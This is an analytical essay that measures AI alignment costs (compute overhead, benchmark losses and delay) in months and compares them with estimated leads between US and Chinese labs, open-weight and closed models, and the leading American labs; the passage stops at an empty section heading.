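# Converting AI alignment costs into months of lead time

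## What alignment costs are and why they are compared with a lead

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system try to do what people want. It takes computing power, staff and time, and it sometimes makes the finished system less capable. Companies that build advanced AI also compete with one another, and observers usually measure a company's lead in months, meaning the time a follower needs to reach a capability level the leader has already reached. Some people who work on AI safety argue that a leading developer has room to be careful because it can use part of its lead for safety work. To check that argument, one needs to measure the resources and capability given up for safety on the same scale as the lead.

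Suppose a safety method needs 20% more computing power, and the developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival. Whether the developer can use the method and stay ahead depends on more than these two numbers. The 20% might apply to all of training or only to a short stage at the end. If the developer has idle chips, the method adds expense but no delay. If every chip is busy and the 20% applies to all of training, a 100-day run takes 120 days. The total delay also depends on whether the extra computing is needed once or repeatedly.

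### The alignment tax

An alignment cost is whatever a developer gives up to make a system aligned, compared with building the same system without that effort. Much of the literature calls it an alignment tax or a safety tax. In *Alignment Tax*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry, markovial points out that the word "tax" can mislead, because the cost may be developer time, extra computing power or lost performance as well as money.

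The earliest use of "alignment tax" that Wiktionary cites is a talk that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. He credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The researcher Rohin Shah commented on Christiano's post of the talk, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), that the tax applied only to alignment, the part of the problem that concerns what a system is trying to do, and not to its competence.

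Usage has since shifted, and many recent papers on the "safety tax" measure how training a model to refuse harmful requests affects it. That is a much smaller job than aligning a system more capable than its makers, so their figures are evidence about present methods but provide little evidence about how much the harder job will require.

With no alignment tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. markovial expects the real tax to fall somewhere in between. Christiano distinguished paying the tax from doing research to lower it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* treats both persuading single developers and helping groups of them to coordinate as part of paying the tax. A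 lead is something a single developer can use to pay it.

### Compute and benchmarks

"Compute" means the arithmetic that computer chips perform, counted in operations. Developers use training compute to produce a model. Most of it has traditionally gone into pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on narrower material. The model uses inference compute each time it answers a question or carries out a task, so the total grows with use.

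A count of operations is a poor guide to capability when models come from different years, because the cost of training a model to a given performance falls as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms by multiplying physical training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. For example, a run of 10^26 operations with algorithms three times as efficient counts as 3 × 10^26.

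An overhead factor works in the opposite direction. It is how many times as much compute the safer method needs for the same result, which is 1.2 in the opening example. A developer with a fixed stock of chips then gets the result that 1/1.2, or about 83%, of its compute would otherwise have produced. The factor means little unless the stage it applies to is also given. In *Emergent Alignment* (2026), a method that steers a model away from misaligned answers made fine-tuning take about 3% longer, in experiments on machines with two consumer graphics cards each. If fine-tuning is a small part of the work, the increase in the total is much smaller than 3%.

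Researchers measure a model's capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The score is typically the percentage that the model gets right. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score so that researchers can compare models over time.

### Performance, development and time to deployment

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, sorted alignment costs into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His examples come mainly from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

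A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. The first InstructGPT scored lower than its baseline on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning. Benchmark points are the natural unit for this tax, though Leike prefers to count the extra inference compute needed to recover the lost score.

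Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give the benchmark version a formal definition. Let J₀ be a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks before safety training and J₁ its score afterwards. The tax is then

T = max(0, J₀ − J₁).

The size of T depends heavily on the method. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on a dataset of short refusals. Its average score on three safety tests rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. They then repeated the training after having the model rephrase the safety examples in its own words. This time safety rose to 96.3% and reasoning accuracy fell to 48.7%, a loss of about 9 points instead of 39. Rephrasing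 does not always help this much. With a different safety dataset, it recovered only 3.4 points.

Sun and colleagues propose a method that reduces the loss to nearly zero. When the safety update to a model's parameters would damage its reasoning, they remove the conflicting part of the update before applying it. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score across five benchmarks of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The paper describes the tax as effectively eliminated, which is a little generous because the same model lost six points on one of the two coding benchmarks, a drop that isn't visible in the average.

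Leike's second kind, the development tax, covers researcher time, compute, human feedback and the software needed to support them. His admittedly rough guess is that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The natural unit for this tax is money or researcher-months. Leike thought that most of the expense did not depend on model size, so its share of the budget would shrink as models grow, except that a more expensive model also justifies a larger alignment team. Some of the burden is hard to price. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts implementation complexity as part of the safety tax, alongside lost capability. Its method adds synthetic documents to the existing training data and needs no new algorithm or architecture.

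The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3, OpenAI took about nine months to collect examples, train on them, gather human comparisons and evaluate the result. By the time Leike wrote, the company could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse data and code. He did not expect the saving to last, because models whose work is too hard for people to evaluate will need new techniques and infrastructure.

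A developer can often lower one of these costs by raising another. Sun and colleagues ran 500 training steps on 1,024 specialised chips to apply their method to DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. The model lost only 1.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so most of the cost was in compute and engineering, which benchmark scores don't measure.

### Performance, cost and date

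*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had earlier made a similar division, between three ways an AI system might lose to its rivals. The system may do the relevant tasks less well (performance), cost more to build or run (cost), or arrive too late (date).

The two schemes match only roughly. Kokotajlo's "cost" includes the expense of running a system, which Leike uses to put a price on lost performance. Leike counts delay only from the end of pretraining, so postponing a training run for safety's sake adds nothing to his third category, but Kokotajlo counts it as delay. Kokotajlo's measure is better for comparison with a lead, because a rival gains on the developer whether the delay comes before or after pretraining ends.

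Of performance, cost and date, only date is already in units of time. A two-month delay can be compared directly with a three-month lead, at least to a first approximation, but a loss of nine benchmark points or a 20% increase in compute must first be converted into months.

The usefulness of converting alignment costs into months depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo sketches one scenario in which a single AI project crosses a threshold, improves very rapidly and gains a decisive advantage. In that scenario, a system twice as capable and half as expensive would lose if it arrived 100 days late. In another scenario, AI systems gradually take over the world economy over several decades. Cost and performance then determine which designs spread, and arrival dates hardly matter. Converting every alignment cost into months therefore assumes that much of the outcome depends on timing. Someone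 who expects the gradual scenario should care more about whether aligned systems stay cheap and capable than about who is three months ahead.

### Spending a lead

The most direct way for a developer to use a lead is to "burn" it by slowing down alone to do safety work, for no longer than it takes rivals to catch up. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes this from dropping out of the race, where a developer slows or stops even though others will overtake it.

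A company may not want to spend its whole lead on safety work. The plan summarised in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead. At some point the company pauses to work on safety. The pause uses most of the lead but not all of it, because the AI systems that take over the work afterwards also need time to proceed safely.

A continuing alignment cost slows a developer for as long as it lasts, so it can use up the developer's lead without any pause. A one-off cost sets the developer back by a fixed amount. If the developer again has a three-month lead and its rival advances at a steady pace, a one-off delay of one month leaves it two months ahead from then on. A continuing cost that slows its progress by 10% takes away a tenth of a month every month. This reduces the lead by less than the one-off delay for the first ten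 months, but uses it up entirely after thirty.

A cost can recur with every model without being a continuing cost in this sense. If alignment training takes three months for each model while work on its successor continues at full speed, each release comes three months late, but the delay does not grow.

Leike makes a related distinction between one-time and recurring expenses in alignment research. If a solution exists that works for models of any size, finding it is a one-time expense. If each generation of models needs new research, the expense recurs, though it may still be affordable. He imagines AI systems doing that research for 1% of what the new model costs to develop. If keeping those systems aligned carries a tax of 1,000%, that adds ten times the original 1%, for a total of 11%. This estimate no longer holds if the performance tax rises from one generation to the next, because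 the costs then compound.

### Costs below zero

Alignment work can also make a product better, in which case the cost is negative. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop it, and companies adopted it widely because customers liked the results. Leike reports that human judges, on prompts from OpenAI's users, on average preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. He adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may have their own cost. The formula of Sun and colleagues cannot produce a negative cost, because its minimum is zero.

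The alignment tax seems to depend on model size. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay that proposes looking for more techniques like RLHF, quotes a 2022 Anthropic finding that alignment training improved large models but made those under about 10 billion parameters perform worse. If that still holds, the heavy losses that Xie and colleagues measured in a 7-billion-parameter model are a poor guide to the largest systems.

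One reader of the essay objected that the gain depends on the comparison, since the same training would probably produce an even more capable model if the judges were told to reward only helpfulness and ignore harm. The essay's reply is that RLHF does far more than teach a model to refuse things. Both points can be true, because the essay compares the aligned model with a raw pretrained model, while the reader compares it with a model that had the same training minus the safety part.

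The second comparison is more useful for a developer worried about its lead. Its rivals use RLHF too, so improving on a raw pretrained model doesn't put it further ahead of them. Safety work that they skip, however, can shorten its lead by months. Another commenter argued that alignment research may make AI more useful on average while safe versions of the most powerful systems remain harder to build than dangerous ones.

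## What a lead of so many months measures

A lead in months is the time between the dates on which two developers reached the same level of capability. On a graph of capability score against date, it is the horizontal distance between the two developers' curves at that level. The vertical distance on a given day is a gap in score, which can grow while the lead in months stays the same.

The horizontal distance usually depends on the level at which it is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the Chinese model Kimi K3, distinguishes two versions of this gap. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level.

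### Looking back and looking forward

Suppose the leader is d points ahead and both curves are roughly straight. The leader gains a points a month and the follower gains b. Then

backward-looking gap = d / a

forward-looking gap = d / b.

If a leader is 12 points ahead and gains 2 points a month, the backward-looking gap is 6 months, however fast the follower moves. A follower who also gains 2 points a month will need 6 months to reach the leader's present level, but one who gains 1 point a month will need 12, and one who gains 3 will need 4. The two gaps are equal only when both sides keep the same pace, and the backward-looking gap doesn't show whether they do.

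A developer that wants to use up its lead needs to know the forward-looking gap, which is how long it could pause before the follower caught up. Published estimates are nearly always backward-looking, since those require no forecast. They understate the time available if the follower progresses more slowly than the leader did, and overstate it if the follower progresses faster.

Kimi K3 shows how far apart the two can be. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced the model on July 16, 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, scaling01 placed it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American models with similar scores. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 took Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations on April 7, and extended the trend of the best Chinese models until it reached Mythos Preview's estimated score.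 It got there in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. The separate trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, Moonshot and Z.ai, gave just under 9 months. So the same rivalry, in the same week, supported a lead of about 5 months or about 11. (The 11 months run from April, so less than 8 of them were left by July.)

So far the follower seems to have moved faster than that. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On it, Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored above Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates within about a point of Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available on October 23, about six and a half months after Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3 had looked much closer to the American models on Artificial Analysis's main index than on Epoch's, so the slower forecast may still be right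 on the ECI.

A predicted lead can be measured once the follower catches up. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a September report from Anthropic, found that Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Mythos Preview had been the first model able to do so, about five months earlier. The length of the lead still depends on what counts as catching up. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index and Mythos Preview scores 165, so GLM-5.3 had the same kind of ability but somewhat less of it.

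### Released models, internal models, compute and know-how

Nearly all published leads compare released models, because only those have public dates and scores. But a developer has a model for some time before outsiders do. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the limited release, and Fable 5 went on general sale on June 9. The date when Anthropic reached roughly this level of capability therefore varies by up to three and a half months, depending on which of these three events one counts.

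The lead in internal models follows from the lead in released ones:

internal lead = released lead + leader's holding time − follower's holding time,

where holding time is the delay between having a model and releasing it. If the released lead is five months, the leader holds its model for three and a half months and the follower holds its own for one, the internal lead is seven and a half months.

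Compute is normally compared as a ratio. Dan Wang, in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, says the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give similar figures in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, reporting that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. They also report that new capacity doubles every nine months. If the American stock has grown at about that rate, a sevenfold advantage is 2.8 doublings, so the United States had China's present stock about 25 months ago.

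Two years is several times longer than any current estimate of the lead in models. Part of the difference is that Chinese companies also use chips outside China. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire, a fellow at the council, cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Another part is know-how, meaning knowledge of which methods work. A follower can acquire it with far less effort than the leader did. A lead in know-how is the time a rival would need to find the same methods unaided. No chart shows this lead, and it can disappear in a day if someone publishes the methods or takes them to another company.

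These four leads differ in how useful they are for safety work. A developer uses up its lead in internal models when it slows its own research. It can use a lead in released models to test a finished system for longer before selling it, which costs revenue but need not slow the next model. A lead in compute helps if it leaves the developer with spare chips for safety research. A lead in know-how helps only indirectly, because the better a company keeps its methods to itself, the longer its rivals need to catch up.

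The choice of rival matters as much. If an American company is six months ahead of every Chinese lab but three weeks ahead of another American lab, it can delay for only three weeks without losing its lead, unless the American rival agrees to slow down too.

### The United States and China

The best-known figures for the American lead come without a calculation. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026), published in The New York Times in September, reported that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months for the leading models. Wang's essay gives six to nine months, and McGuire, speaking in July, said six to eight. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), published in Tom's Hardware at the end of November, warned that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on copying. That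 figure describes a possible future gap, so it adds little support to Wang's upper figure.

These people probably read the same few measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In one of these measurements, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model from spring 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used 16 benchmarks in five domains to give each of 35 models a single capability score, then drew trend lines through the best American and the best Chinese models.

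After Kimi K3 came out, estimates of the gap diverged. scaling01 put it at 6.1 months, based on trend lines on the ECI. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site ifeng, says Kimi K3 cut the gap from more than a year to about four months. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, says the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. That matches the launch-day scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where scaling01 found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months, but it doesn't match the ECI or the results of two governments' tests of the model on cyberattacks.

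The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the announcement. One test, ExploitBench, has 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The best American models gained the ability to run any code on the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The second test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest models finished it six and seven times.

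The assessment reports scores but no lag in months. McGuire reads it as showing a gap of about six months in cyber capabilities. That is a reasonable reading of a trend chart, but Kimi K3's place on the chart is based on ExploitBench alone, and the two institutes call all the results preliminary. They also tested the American models with safeguards switched off, so the results compare what the models can do, which is what a lead should measure, rather than what customers can get them to do.

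For released models overall, six months was a fair central estimate of the lead in the summer of 2026, but by the autumn it may have been too high. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model in Raschka's comparison, matched the level an American model had reached 93 days earlier. By that index, the lead was about three months. Wang's estimate of six to nine months, made three weeks before, requires either a different measure or a belief that public scores overstate Chinese models' abilities.

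### Closed and open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the comparison between open and closed models overlaps heavily with the one between countries, and the open-closed comparison has better data.

To measure the lag, Raschka takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first publicly available closed model with at least that score, and counts the days between. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on November 4. Claude Fable 5.1 had matched that score on September 1, so the lag was 64 days. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

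Which release counts depends on the purpose. For someone worried about misuse, the relevant date is November 4, when outsiders could remove the safeguards. For a rival developer, it is October 23, when Moonshot began selling access, which makes the lag 52 days. Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that no open-weight or soon-to-be open-weight model had ever scored so high relative to the frontier.

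Other general measures give slightly longer lags. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been behind by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. Its page *Open-weight models* dates that result to May and also lists an average of about three months from October 2025. A Mozilla report also found a four-month lag, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

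The lag is longer on cybersecurity. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for models released between January and September 2025. The institute matched models by performance and compared their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks, where the model must carry out a long attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. UK AISI trusts the network result less because it tested on fewer networks than short tasks.

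It also warns that the figure doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The follower had matched models from before the jump, which is little help in estimating the forward-looking gap, in this case the time the follower would need to make the jump itself.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 where closed models were six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind this estimate in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

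### The leading American labs

The American labs are much closer to one another than to anyone else. 佘 describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as taking turns in the lead through September and October 2026. Their release dates and scores give a rough idea of the lag between them.

On October 23, according to Willison, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 on September 1. OpenAI matched it within a month by releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Google matched it within six weeks by releasing Argon to the public on October 13, or within about four if the September 30 release to partners counts. Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 in September, so by October 23 it had been ahead of both companies at the higher level for between three and eight weeks.

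The order is different on the ECI. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 were tied for first at 169, with Argon and Fable 5.1 at 166. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174.

How far behind OpenAI was on that day depends on a difference of a fraction of a point between Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If Opus 5.5 was truly as good as Astra, Anthropic had been at Astra's level since September, and OpenAI was six to ten weeks behind. If Astra was slightly better, Anthropic did not pass it until November 9, and OpenAI's backward-looking gap was zero. Bogaart and colleagues give a 72% probability that Astra is more capable.

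The forward-looking gap is a little easier to estimate. OpenAI's best ECI score rose by about ten points between April and September, or two points a month. At that pace, OpenAI would need two and a half months to gain the five points that separated Astra from Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 was still the best publicly available closed model in Raschka's comparison on December 3, three and a half weeks after its release.

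This suggests a lead of several weeks for the leading American lab, with two or three months as a plausible upper end. The estimate is rough, and which lab leads depends on the index and the month.

### How 3% can be many months

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals, citing Bloomberg Intelligence. The gap had been 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The article also cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. Within weeks of the 3% figure, Wang put the gap at six to nine months. These numbers can all be right, because the percentages measure differences in score rather than time.

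Converting a difference in test scores into months means dividing it by the number of points the leader gains each month, which varies enormously between tests. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or 5.2 points a month. At that pace, three points equal about 17 days of progress. On a test where the leader gains half a point a month, they equal six months.

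Scores often rise slowly near the top of a scale. A model that gets 92% of the questions right scores only three points below one that gets 95%, but it makes 60% more mistakes. Gaining the last few points may take as long as gaining the previous thirty. A percentage is even less informative on an index like the ECI, whose zero point is arbitrary.

With Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap in index points and the lag in days moved separately. 佘 reports that when the model launched in October, Artificial Analysis expected it to reduce the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 index points to 3. By early December the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Yet between the release of its weights and December 3, Kimi's lag on Raschka's measure grew only from 64 days to 93. New American models had pushed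 up the frontier, which immediately widened the gap in points but did not change the date on which a closed model had first matched Kimi.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, attaches the same warning to a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. It had matched GPT-5.4, with an index score of 51, but the best closed model was already at 60.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

The choice of benchmark probably matters most. On the same day, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on one index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on another. scaling01 blames the difference on how Artificial Analysis builds its index, which gives 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems and doesn't adjust for how hard each test is. In Epoch AI's own results, the lag for open-weight models ranges from four months on the general index to about seven months on furniture assembly.

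Public tests also seem to make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, even unintentionally, so the private figure is better evidence of general ability. Moonshot's launch results were extremely selective. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks and none tested cybersecurity. Kimi K3 still lost to Fable 5 on most of them.

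A fixed set of tests also stops distinguishing models as the best ones approach full marks. SemiAnalysis rescales the scores so that the best result of each era counts as 100. On that scale, DeepSeek V3 nearly tied GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5, but the tests were those of GPT-4o's generation.

Release timing adds error because the definition uses smooth curves, while models come out at intervals. Kimi K3's ECI score fell between those of two OpenAI models, one released on February 5 and the other on March 5. Matching it to the earlier model gives a lead of 5.3 months, and matching it to the later one gives 4.4. scaling01 prefers trend lines through many releases, which avoid this choice but hide sudden changes of pace.

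Uncertainty in the score itself is a bigger problem. The 90% range for Kimi K3 ran from 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch AI's table, closed models reached the bottom of that range on December 11, 2025 and the top on April 23, 2026. The lag could therefore have been anywhere from 2.8 to 7.1 months, before allowing for error in the American scores.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's, makes the lead harder to interpret. McGuire says companies send a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of queries and get a good part of an expensive process almost for free. He adds that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude. Anthropic, which sells competing models and so has an interest in this account, says Chinese labs have stayed close through large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats the practice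 as a campaign to extract American capabilities. According to 佘, Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of its own changes to the architecture. 佘 adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro still improved after the American labs had strengthened their defences against copying.

Both sides may be partly right, but which is closer to the truth matters to anyone planning to use up a lead. A follower that learns mainly from the leader's released models will slow down when the leader stops releasing them, so the future gap will be longer than the trend suggests. If the follower relies on its own research, a pause by the leader won't slow it at all. Benchmark scores aren't enough to tell these cases apart. scaling01 notes that Chinese labs' scores on Artificial Analysis's index have risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. Distillation would explain this, but so would training towards popular tests,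 or following being easier than leading.

The scores leave out models that only their developers can test. Raschka says that labs may have reached these levels earlier in private. In July, scaling01 argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger systems and had presumably finished training GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, both of which came out in September. Scaling01 also guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could hide another month of the American lead.

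A month or two of unannounced progress changes the size of an American lab's lead over a Chinese rival, but probably not which of them is ahead. Among the American labs, it could also change which one is ahead. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. That is about as long as the gap between Anthropic and its closest competitors, so we can't tell from the public rankings which of them has the most capable model in-house.

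## Turning extra compute into months

Needing extra training compute delays a developer because effective compute takes time to grow. If a safety method doubles the compute needed to reach a given capability, the developer will reach that capability later by the number of months effective compute takes to double.

### The formula

Let g be the factor by which a developer's effective compute grows in a year, and k the overhead factor of the safety method. To get the result that a given amount of effective compute would have produced without the method, the developer needs k times as much. Growth supplies that after t years, where

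g^t = k.

Taking logarithms and multiplying by 12 gives

delay in months = 12 × ln k / ln g.

If effective compute grows sixfold a year, a method that needs 20% more compute, as in the example at the start, causes a delay of 12 × 0.182 / 1.79, or 1.2 months. At that growth rate, each extra percent of compute adds about two days while the overhead is small, and each doubling adds 4.6 months.

A method that adds the same overhead to every model delays a developer once, by a fixed number of months, because the developer's effective compute grows at the same rate with or without it.

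Delay in months, for three overheads and four growth rates:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | 10% more compute (k = 1.1) | Twice the compute (k = 2) | Ten times the compute (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (software only) | 1.0 | 7.6 | 25 |
| 6× (software only) | 0.6 | 4.6 | 15 |
| 15× (6× software, 2.5× hardware) | 0.4 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 24× (6× software, 4× hardware) | 0.4 | 2.6 | 8.7 |

The formula assumes a fixed budget. A developer that can rent 20% more chips loses money but no time. A developer can also keep the same chips and train for longer. The pseudonymous gw (2026) says in *gw's Shortform* that outside estimates for the length of the largest training runs are usually three to four months. Adding 20% to a run of three and a half months takes three weeks, less than the formula's 1.2 months. With a tenfold overhead, training for longer would add more than 31 months, twice the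 delay in the sixfold row. Training for longer also delays the next run if it needs the same chips. With a 20% overhead, the next run would start three weeks late, and it would finish six weeks late if it also took 20% longer.

A second assumption is that the overhead applies to all of the training compute. If it multiplies the compute for only one stage by m, and that stage originally used a share s of the total, then the overall multiplier is k = 1 + s(m − 1). For example, doubling the compute for a stage that used a fifth of the total gives k = 1.2.

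The overhead must also stay the same as models grow. Suppose the overhead factor starts at 1.1 and doubles every year because larger models are harder to align. With sixfold growth, the delay is 0.6 months at first, 5.3 months after one year and 9.9 months after two. The delay keeps growing, so no fixed lead can cover it for long.

### The growth of training compute

The last row of the table multiplies a sixfold gain in software by fourfold growth in the physical compute used for each new model. Fourfold is probably too high for the recent past. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

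Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to algorithms. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, so other companies may well use more compute.

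"Most" doesn't rule out larger models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that the figure includes post-training, the stages after pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's biggest models went above 10^26, and assumes 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5. He guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for a still larger model, whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027. That would be a fivefold jump after a period with little growth, so a yearly average would hide how uneven the growth is.

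The third row uses a lower growth rate. According to the Epoch figures quoted earlier, new AI computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5 times a year. If the compute behind each model grew at that rate and software gains were sixfold, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year. This is a better default than 24, but using it lengthens the delay from a doubling by only two weeks, so the larger uncertainty is in the software.

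### The growth of software efficiency

Software efficiency improves when better algorithms or better training data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Researchers can't observe the rate of improvement directly, so they infer it from the release dates, training compute and test scores of existing models, and their estimates differ widely.

The traditional figure is threefold a year, which Ho and others estimated in 2024 from pretraining alone. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes two similar estimates: a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a result of about threefold from Gundlach and colleagues, who looked at open models and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. Despite this agreement, the 2024 estimate is very uncertain. With updated data, its 95% range runs from 1.5 to 64.

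The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each model a capability score C that combines many benchmarks, and assumed that

C = s × ln F + b,

where F is training compute, s is how much the score gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the software. To find s, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. The members of a family share the same algorithms and data, so compute should explain the differences between them. The average was 0.168. They then found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much.

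The result depends heavily on s. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but saw no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1 to 50. They got about ninefold when they instead tracked the models with the best software at each date, which need not be the most capable ones. Sixfold is better than ninefold for estimating a leading developer's delay, because it describes the models that advanced the frontier.

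After allowing for post-training, the Epoch AI essay's best guess is higher, at tenfold a year with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Most other estimates miss much of the gain from post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. The essay also lists reasons to distrust all these estimates. Some assume that every lab has equally good software at any given time, and correcting for that could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower in one case. Developers also train their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes the software look better than it is.

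How much this matters depends on the size of the overhead. If the yearly growth factor is between 2 and 50, a 10% overhead adds a delay of nine days to seven weeks, which is short compared with a six-month lead. Doubling the compute needed adds two months to a year, or between a third of that lead and twice its length.

### Gains that depend on scale

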